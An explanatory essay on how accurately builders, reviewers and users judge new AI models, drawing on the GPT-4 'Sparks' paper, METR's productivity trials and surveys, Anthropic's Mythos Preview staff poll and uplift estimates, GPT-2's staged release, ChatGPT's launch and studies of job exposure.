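Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, also tested an early version of GPT-4. Their March 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, called the model a "true paradigm shift" and a first step toward increasingly general intelligent systems, The Decoder reported. They gave GPT-4 unusual problems and judged its answers. One problem was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they wouldn't fall over. According to WinBuzzer (2023), the solution was so ingenious that the researchers wondered whether they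 were seeing a new form of intelligence.

Unusual problems have an advantage over standard tests because the model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. But one clever solution doesn't show how often the model can solve such problems. The same researchers also chose the problems and judged the results, and they acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

Critics were harsher. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper a press release posing as science, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw it as an example of companies turning research papers into "P.R. pitches", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate*. As Marcus's question suggests, the paper's claim is too vague to be proved wrong, so it is hard to count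 the paper as an overestimate. Its many examples are more useful than its title. Labenz, who had used the model himself, thought Microsoft's papers were the next best thing to trying it.

Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, told the *New York Times* that he began as a skeptic and then felt frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear". His reaction doesn't fit the idea that people start out dazzled and then calm down. First impressions can also be too low, since a person who expects little from a model may need time to discover how good it is.

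Altman described the more familiar pattern on launch day, when he wrote that GPT-4 was flawed and limited, and seemed "more impressive on first use" than after more time with it (Fortune, 2023). A year later he said that GPT-4 "kind of sucks", at least relative to where OpenAI needed to be (Fortune, 2024). Both remarks may have been partly tactical, since the first lowered expectations for a product on the day it went on sale, and the second came as he was predicting another big jump with GPT-5.

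Even if Altman was sincere, fading admiration doesn't prove that the first judgment was too high. New users of GPT-4 compared it with GPT-3, while Altman in 2024 was comparing it with models he hoped to build. A proper test would be to ask users on their first day, and again two months later, to estimate GPT-4's success rate on a fixed set of tasks, then compare both estimates with the measured rate.

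### Builders, loyal users and critics

Sociologists of science have reason to expect the people closest to a technology to doubt it more than its supporters do. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) draws on Donald MacKenzie's study of how engineers and officials established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. People who were committed to the missile program but only used the figures were the most confident. Outsiders who distrusted the program or preferred a rival technology also doubted the figures, as Barry Goldwater did when he made missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. The "trough" is this low point in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the work.

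Harry Collins had earlier proposed a simpler pattern, in which scientific results look more certain from a distance. Scientists working on a disputed question see the arguments and judgment calls behind each result, but much of this is lost by the time the result reaches a television audience. MacKenzie differs mainly in expecting distant people who are hostile to be doubtful.

Both theories are about certainty rather than optimism, but the people most certain of a company's favorable description of its new model will also be the most optimistic about the model. The table compares what the two theories imply for such a description with what would happen if first use inflates judgment.

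| Group | First use inflates judgment | MacKenzie's certainty trough | Collins's distance effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who built the model | Excited at first, cooler by launch | Doubtful | Most doubtful |
| Invited reviewers | Most excited, because launch comes soon after their first use | Most confident, if they are committed to the technology | More confident than the engineers |
| The public | Excited after trying it, then cooler | Fans confident, critics doubtful | Most confident |

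Reactions to GPT-4 fit the certainty trough fairly well. OpenAI's staff hesitated, while Labenz, a devoted customer, and the researchers at Microsoft, a business partner, were much surer that the model was a breakthrough. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, was unimpressed. But Labenz had only just started using the model when he reached his verdict, so the first-use explanation fits his case equally well.

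The reactions to GPT-5 fit MacKenzie's theory less well. OpenAI made the boldest claims, most of the invited developers were more careful, and many ordinary users were disappointed. This also counts against Collins's pattern. It is reasonable to reply that MacKenzie's theory doesn't predict modesty from chief executives and marketing teams, because they don't build models. But the theory can't be tested if people are sorted into groups after they have spoken.

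People who train a language model discover many of its abilities by trying it, as outside testers do, whereas an engineer who designs a missile guidance system knows where its errors come from. A model's developers should know better than anyone how fragile a published test score is, but they have no similar advantage in judging how useful the model will be to a law firm.

### Forecasts by clinical investigators

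The closest measured parallel comes from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials in advance and often publish the results later. Jonathan Kimmelman, who studies research ethics at McGill University, and his colleagues have used these registrations and results to check researchers' forecasts. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials. They asked each investigator for three probabilities: that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish on time. Investigators from 740 trials answered. The table compares their forecasts with what happened in the trials whose outcomes were known by 2019.

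| Outcome | Trials | Average forecast | Actual rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | +16.3 points |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | +36.1 points |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | +58.8 points |

Benjamin and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The investigators running the trials scored 0.25 on benefit, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on finishing on time. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular trial, and gave each one the 27% rate at which trials generally finish on time, would have done much better on that last question, scoring 0.14.

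The investigators had useful information about whether their treatments would work but almost none about the schedule, where they were most optimistic. When a trial that found a benefit is compared with one that didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about 76% of the time. For finishing dates the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. If AI developers are similar, their judgments of what a model can do deserve more trust than their predicted dates.

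These results show overestimation, but they don't establish proximity bias, because no outsiders forecast the same trials. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response for 3 neurology randomized trials*, compared forecasts from 71 neurology experts. Researchers involved in the trials and independent experts were about equally accurate, and Benjamin and colleagues note that those involved were no more optimistic about the treatments. This more direct test found no proximity bias, though three trials are too few to settle the matter.

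Other studies suggest that experts' optimism depends on the question. When 137 oncologists each forecast five trials within their own subspecialty, they put the probability of success at 34% on average. The actual success rate was 40%, so as a group they were slightly too pessimistic.

Forecasts about repeated laboratory experiments were less encouraging. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 138 experts and 58 novices forecast whether independent laboratories would reproduce the results of the original cancer studies. Kimmelman told KCUR (2017) that most researchers were too optimistic, and that those who knew the particular field best did somewhat worse than prominent scientists from related fields. This is some evidence that familiarity with a field can make people's judgment worse, even of other people's work.

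Money doesn't explain the optimism in any simple way. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size calculations* examined the effect sizes researchers expected when planning trials. Overestimation was small in industry-sponsored trials, where the most money was at stake, and appeared worse in trials that investigators had started themselves. It was also substantial where planners relied on expert opinion, and minimal or absent where they had data from a pilot study. These categories overlap, so the pilot data may not be the reason overestimation was lower.

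The parallel with AI testing is weakest for invited reviewers. A lead investigator forecasts the result of a project that has barely begun, while a reviewer has already used the finished product, or something close to it. Investigators also set their own targets and are responsible for meeting them, so a high forecast may partly reflect determination. Investigators are more like employees predicting when their company's next model will be ready and how well it will score. The survey was also limited because only one investigator in six replied, and they weren't rewarded for accurate forecasts.

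Patients may be a better comparison for enthusiastic users. Kane, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 249 experts on Parkinson's disease and 256 patients who followed research on it (*Comparison of Patient and Expert Perceptions of the Attainment of Research Milestones*). Patients' average estimates of the chance of success for four kinds of planned trial ranged from 56% to 63%, and experts' from 40% to 50%. The patients' greater optimism fits both MacKenzie's loyal users and Collins's distance effect.

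Patients and experts gave similar forecasts for most of the 11 research milestones in the survey. They differed by more than 10 percentage points only on whether a rigorous trial would show within six years that exercise affects the progression of the disease. Patients put the chance at 64% and experts at 53%. Kane and colleagues suggest that many patients were drawing on their own good experiences with exercise. The survey compared only the two groups' forecasts, so the patients may have been overgeneralizing from those experiences or may have known something the experts had missed.

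## How well people measure their own speed-up from a new model

Hardly anyone does the same piece of work twice, once with an AI model and once without it. When people estimate how much faster a model makes them, they compare the time they took with a guess at how long they would have taken without it. Researchers can get around this by randomly choosing which tasks a person may do with AI. METR did this in early 2025, with models that are now long out of date.

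### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and earned $150 an hour for taking part. Each of them listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study covered 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

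The developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Their forecast was 43 percentage points too optimistic and their later estimate was 39 points too optimistic, so they learned very little about their own speed from doing the work. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even if it was only 2%, their later estimate was 22 points too optimistic.

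The developers recorded their own hours, but each did only about 15 tasks, and some tasks were much harder than others. One person could hardly notice a 20% difference in a sample like that, so the developers probably judged their speed by how the work had felt.

People who did none of the work were even further off. Machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. Both groups had detailed information about the study. The developers forecast a gain 14 or 15 points smaller, so their proximity bias was negative if they count as the people close to the work. All the tools were public, though, so the trial measured the effect of familiarity with the work, not the effect of early access to a model.

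The slowdown doesn't generalize far. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might explain it and found evidence that five contributed. Many of the five were specific to very experienced developers working on large, mature projects with strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. In an earlier experiment, programmers using AI built a very basic web server 56% faster, but that task is much easier for a model, which was probably trained on many similar programs. The gap between felt and measured speed is harder to dismiss, because the developers had every chance to notice it.

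### Why a second trial gave no reliable figure

METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025, with more recent tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the raw results leaned toward a speed-up. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

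METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks by hand. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

These choices make the measured speed-up too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it cuts the total from 600 minutes to 450, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 420 minutes by hand and 360 with AI, and the saving appears to be only 14%. The trial also loses developers who decline to take part because AI would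 speed up all ten of their tasks.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who didn't want to give up AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, work without AI would look faster than it was, which would also hide some of the benefit of AI.

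Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers often did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, which made it hard for them to say how long the task had taken them. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its raw figures were likely too low. It could not say by how much. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is some evidence that it helped them, but it is mostly evidence of what they believed, and the developers in early 2025 had believed in a speed-up they weren't getting.

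### Why people report more speed than value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three other questions were about value, meaning how much more useful AI made their work to them, their team or their bosses. For one of these, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

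The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

An example adapted from METR shows how large the difference can be. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Doing the week's work without AI would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the academic would not have built the website and would have spent those four hours on something else that was probably about as useful. The week's work may therefore be worth only slightly more than a week's work without AI, and AI produced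 no speed-up on the tasks that would have been worth doing anyway.

Value can also rise by more than speed, for instance if AI lets a researcher do an important analysis that would otherwise have been impossible. METR thinks this is less common. It was surprised that the gap between people's answers about value and about speed wasn't larger.

People also find value hard to estimate. METR designed two of its value questions to produce nearly the same answer, but they didn't. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, compared with 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR points out that the 2025 figure is consistent with what developers in its first trial believed, since a 24% cut in time means working 1.3 times as fast. Those developers were actually working at about 0.84 times their normal speed (1 divided by 1.19). The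 survey respondents did different work and may have remembered correctly, but the match with the trial can't confirm this, because both groups could have had the same false impression.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group METR examined. METR weakly favors the explanation that they corrected for a bias they knew about from the first trial. They may also have corrected too much because they were confident in their own organization's finding, or there may be less for AI to do in their work.

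METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In two cases it could see public results of the work, and it was confident that both people had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew about AI agents. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. None of the seven cases clearly supported the respondent's number, but they were chosen for being extreme, so they can't show how much people exaggerate in more ordinary answers.

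Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, perhaps because AI helped them more or because enthusiasts both use it more and rate it more highly. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is consistent with a large gain, but METR considered it weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

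### The poll about Mythos Preview

Anthropic polled its staff in March 2026, in a setting where outsiders could check very little. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, 130 employees from its research teams took part. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. An early version of the model had been released internally on February 24, so few respondents could have used it for more than about five weeks.

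Anthropic had already published a different kind of average in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was also about four. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, so 2 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4, while their ordinary average is 5. Very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average, and they hardly affect a median. Since the median and the geometric mean were both near four, a few very high answers probably don't explain the result.

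The question's wording avoids part of the problem with the academic's website, because it limits the comparison to projects that people would have worked on anyway. But within those projects, they could still have added charts, tests and tools that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers can overestimate such gains. Anthropic still found the overall claim plausible.

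Respondents compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, so the fourfold figure also includes gains they could already get from earlier models. If an earlier model had already doubled someone's output, Mythos Preview would only have to double it again to reach a factor of four. Anthropic had surveyed staff about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but METR (2026) judged that those answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

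The difference between Anthropic's fourfold gain and the threefold gain in speed that METR's respondents reported may not be due to proximity bias, because the two groups used different models, answered different questions and did different jobs. METR has proposed running the same survey inside the major AI companies, which would remove at least the difference in wording.

Despite the roughly fourfold productivity gain reported in the poll, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, because experiments still need computing power. It thought that doubling the pace through staff productivity alone would require a gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. If progress were proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, that power would be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

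Anthropic had another reason for caution. During the model's first weeks of internal use, roughly when the poll was taken, employees made several specific claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that because it had focused on positive claims, which can shrink on inspection, it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

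### Four times what?

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained that readers of the system card couldn't tell what the fourfold figure measured. Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it, though it later described the method in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Greenblatt listed several things that "uplift", the usual word for a gain from AI, could mean.

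| Measure | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would staff have to work, without AI, to match the benefit they now get from it? |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff of the same kind, without AI, would match that benefit? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Fraction of work done by AI | How much of the work, such as lines of code, did AI do? |

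The same company could get very different numbers from these four questions. Serial labor acceleration covers everything employees do, including meetings and thinking, so a model that only helps with coding can't raise it much. The same amount of parallel acceleration is worth less, because some steps have to wait for others no matter how many people are available. Current work acceleration counts the website in full, even though nobody would have built it by hand. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, its staff haven't become ten times as fast, because they still have to explain what they want and check the results.

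Greenblatt guessed that the serial labor acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55, and perhaps 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in these numbers and didn't derive them from data. He also thought that the Anthropic employees who had considered the matter carefully would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the true figure was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding would fall from about four years to about 1.3 years.

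To work out what such an acceleration would do to AI progress, he used a simple formula:

*research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45*

Here labor is the serial labor acceleration, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If labor becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. Better research is only part of AI progress, however. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to research and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress then speeds up by:

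*(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75*

So even if Anthropic's staff had become four times as fast, Greenblatt would agree with the company that overall progress had not doubled, but he would put it closer to doubling than Anthropic does. By his formula, progress doubles when labor becomes about 5.3 times as fast, far less than the fortyfold gain that Anthropic mentioned.

The result depends heavily on the exponents, which Greenblatt chose by judgment. He considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labor is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. A fourfold labor acceleration would make overall progress about 2.1 times as fast at 0.7, but only about 1.3 times as fast at 0.3. Even at 0.3, doubling the pace of progress would take a labor acceleration of about 21-fold, so Anthropic's fortyfold figure is outside his range. He suggested that Anthropic might be relying on an unpublished model of AI progress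 that differs greatly from the public ones, or that it might not regard its poll as a measure of labor acceleration. The second explanation seems more likely, because Anthropic itself thought the poll's answer was too high.

### An estimate from the code itself

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to estimate the gain without asking people how productive they felt. Kwa started from the finding in *When AI builds itself* that the average contributor at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

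Researchers do many things besides coding, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa assumed that they had spent about half their time coding before AI, and that AI didn't help with anything else. A standard formula from economics, called a Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives:

*research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5*

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, a researcher produces 8^0.5, or about 2.83 times as much research.

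Economists would ask whether the formula exaggerates how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tested this and found that the estimated gain in research output barely changes. If extra code is of little use without more ideas and analysis, researchers would spend less time coding, and they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding about 23 times as fast. They would put the hours they saved into other work, and their research output would rise by a factor of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding, so AI would need to make coding only about five times as fast for the same eightfold increase in code, and research output would rise by a factor of 2.91.

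The share of time spent on coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because most people Kwa asked thought it reasonable, but Kwa described the true figure as very uncertain. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the same formula would give a gain of two (the cube root of eight).

The other large uncertainty is how much the additional code is worth. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa divided the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83, which gave about 4.4. After also allowing for AI to help less with high-stakes code than with routine code, Kwa got a gain between 1.84 and 2.08. But code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026. Wordier code probably doesn't explain most of that later rise, because AI was already writing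 most of the code in late 2025 and Kwa saw little sign that newer models were much wordier.

Some of the code is also barely useful. People at METR have used AI to make a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. They would not have written such code by hand. Kwa's method assumes that people spend their time in whatever way most helps their research, but they may also let AI write code because it is fun. The developers in the 2025 trial could choose not to use AI, but they used it even though it slowed them down.

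If AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, and half of what remains is worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7. The basic formula then gives a gain of only 1.63, close to Greenblatt's guess. On the other hand, if AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive in their other work, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2. Weighing these adjustments, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed with this conclusion.

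The poll and the eightfold figure come from different quarters, which makes the poll look slightly more accurate than it should. Anthropic held the poll in March, and in the first quarter of 2026 its staff produced only 5.8 times as much code as before. With that figure, the basic formula gives about 2.4 instead of 2.83. The figure for March alone was probably higher, because January and most of February came before the model's internal release.

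The table shows the results of Greenblatt's formula for different estimates of the staff's speed-up, with no increase in computing power for experiments. The results are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

| Labor acceleration | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55, Greenblatt's guess | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 2.5, Kwa's central estimate | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| 4, if the poll measured labor acceleration correctly | 2.15 | 1.75 |
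| 5.3, the level needed to double progress | 2.50 | 2.00 |

With these exponents, all three estimates are consistent with Anthropic's statement that its overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. The table therefore can't show whether the staff were right, since a gain of 1.55 and a gain of 4 both fit that statement.

### How much to discount a self-report

One way to correct the poll is to assume that Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed by as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, but the result depends on whether we treat the error as a fixed number of minutes or as a ratio. Someone who is four times as productive needs 25 minutes for work that would take 100 minutes without AI. For work of that length, the developers believed they had needed 80 minutes but had needed 119. Adding the 39-minute difference to 25 gives 64 minutes, a gain of about 1.56 times. Multiplying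 25 by the ratio of 119 to 80, about 1.49, gives about 37 minutes, a gain of 2.7 times.

The first correction happens to match Greenblatt's guess, and the second comes close to Kwa's estimate. The trial gives no reason to prefer either method, and both assume that the error 16 people made with early-2025 tools also applies to Anthropic's researchers a year later. Those researchers had far more practice with AI, which might have made them better judges, but they were also rating their own employer's product.

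Kwa's estimate is evidence that doesn't depend on how fast people feel they work. Taken at face value, the amount of code at Anthropic supports a gain of two to three times, and only generous allowances for wordy or useless code bring that below two. It supports the fourfold gain only if AI also helped a great deal with work other than coding. AI had probably made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, as the poll found, but the poll's figure was probably too high.

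Self-reports are more useful for comparisons than for absolute levels. If the same people answer the same question in each survey and overstate their speed-up by a similar proportion each time, a rise from one survey to the next can still be real. People can also report which kinds of work AI has changed, and you can't learn that from counting lines of code. If staff say they feel four times as productive, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the new model is useful to them, but should be wary of using that figure in a forecast.

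To get better estimates, METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's gain with less bias than the employee does. Greenblatt would prefer answers from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if those employees don't represent the whole staff, with the answers ideally collected by an outside group. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it can compare the gain they expect by March 2027 with the gain they report then. It has also suggested a stricter test, in which people are asked what they would accept to go without AI for a month and some of them then have it taken away.

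## Expectations before release compared with later use

Once a model is public, anyone can compare what its first users expected with what other people later did with it. The comparison works best when someone recorded a numerical prediction beforehand, which is rare. OpenAI has one of the longest records, including a warning about harm, made years too early, and a success that almost nobody at the company expected.

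### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce fake posts, spam and phishing messages. The company wrote that it was not sure withholding the model was the right decision.

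OpenAI disclosed that it had picked GPT-2's sample texts by hand. On familiar topics such as Brexit, the model wrote reasonable text about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. A spammer could still use the model despite these failures by throwing away the bad texts.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The first version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. In August, OpenAI still planned to stop the releases if a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to.

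Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. But when OpenAI published the full model, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

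The delay may have prevented some misuse. It can't be the whole explanation, because other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI also couldn't monitor what people did with copies they had downloaded, and nine months is a short time.

MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field needed practice at handling risky research before it built something truly dangerous. By that reasoning, the delay was worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless. Clark and two of his co-authors on the announcement later co-founded Anthropic, which held back Mythos Preview in 2026 because it was good at finding security flaws.

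OpenAI learned more about misuse once it had customers. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that much of this misuse took forms the company hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared people would generate long misleading articles, but found that the limits had little effect on violations.

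The original fears eventually came true with better models. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, according to Carrier Management (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a foreign author. These cases show that such misuse exists, but not how much harm it does or how much of it would have happened without AI.

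The 2019 announcement gave no probabilities or dates, so it is impossible to calculate exactly how far its predictions were too high or too low. Its warning about GPT-2 was too pessimistic, but it gave a fairly good, though incomplete, list of what people would later try with language models.

### How little OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

An OpenAI team began building a chatbot in early 2022, partly because conversation would provide constant feedback for training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in an interview for *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) that people who tried it before release didn't take to it and weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried making expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the data to train them, and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told *Forbes*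 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

According to the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before ChatGPT launched and found only about five of the answers acceptable. The company debated whether to launch at all.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed one million users within five days, so even that guess was too low by more than 900,000. Altman later said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which is consistent with the bets. Several weeks after launch, with use still rising, he told staff at their Christmas party that interest would die down.

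OpenAI's revenue forecasts were also too low, even though the company already knew how popular ChatGPT was when it made them. Documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 projected $200 million for that year and $1 billion for 2024. Capital Brief later described ChatGPT as on track to gross $1 billion. That is about five times the 2023 forecast, if "on track" refers to the calendar year rather than the pace of sales at the time. OpenAI was raising money when it made the forecasts, so it had a reason to aim high.

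Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how many people used ChatGPT. A popular estimate of 100 million users after two months came from SimilarWeb, which infers traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, put more trust in a report of over 30 million users from two people who knew the internal figures. By November 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million users.

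OpenAI's staff had judged the model's capability about right. GPT-3.5 had been available to developers for months, and tests showed no jump in capability. But they underestimated what would happen when anyone could use the model for free without knowing how to word a request. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, thought that staff who were used to the models "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". In her account, this familiarity led the company to expect too little, the opposite of how a dazzled new user reacts.

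Most of these stories were told after a success, when having been surprised made for a better story. The betting pool and the revenue documents are stronger evidence, although the only source for the pool is one employee's account. Neither can show that being close to the models led people to underestimate them, because comparable outsiders didn't forecast the same numbers and might have guessed just as low.

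### GPT-4 and the jobs it could affect

In March 2023, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much American work language models could speed up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Human raters and GPT-4 reviewed 19,265 tasks from a government database, such as monitoring a computer system for problems. They labeled a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality.

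The best-known result was that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. These figures include the effects of software that nobody had built yet. When the human raters counted only what the models could already do with text and code, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed. The share rose to as much as 49% when they also counted added software and other kinds of generative AI.

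Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when people would adopt the technology, and warned that a feasible speed-up might never happen for social, economic or regulatory reasons. Later job losses, or the lack of them, therefore can't prove their estimate wrong. But anyone who read "80%" as a forecast of upheaval within a few years would have greatly overestimated the change.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied the same exposure measure to records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found no economy-wide displacement by June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower relative to the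 less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

AI may not have caused all of this. The gap shrinks after accounting for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI, which is the central point of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, but the gap kept widening well after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may be playing a meaningful role but don't claim to have proved it.

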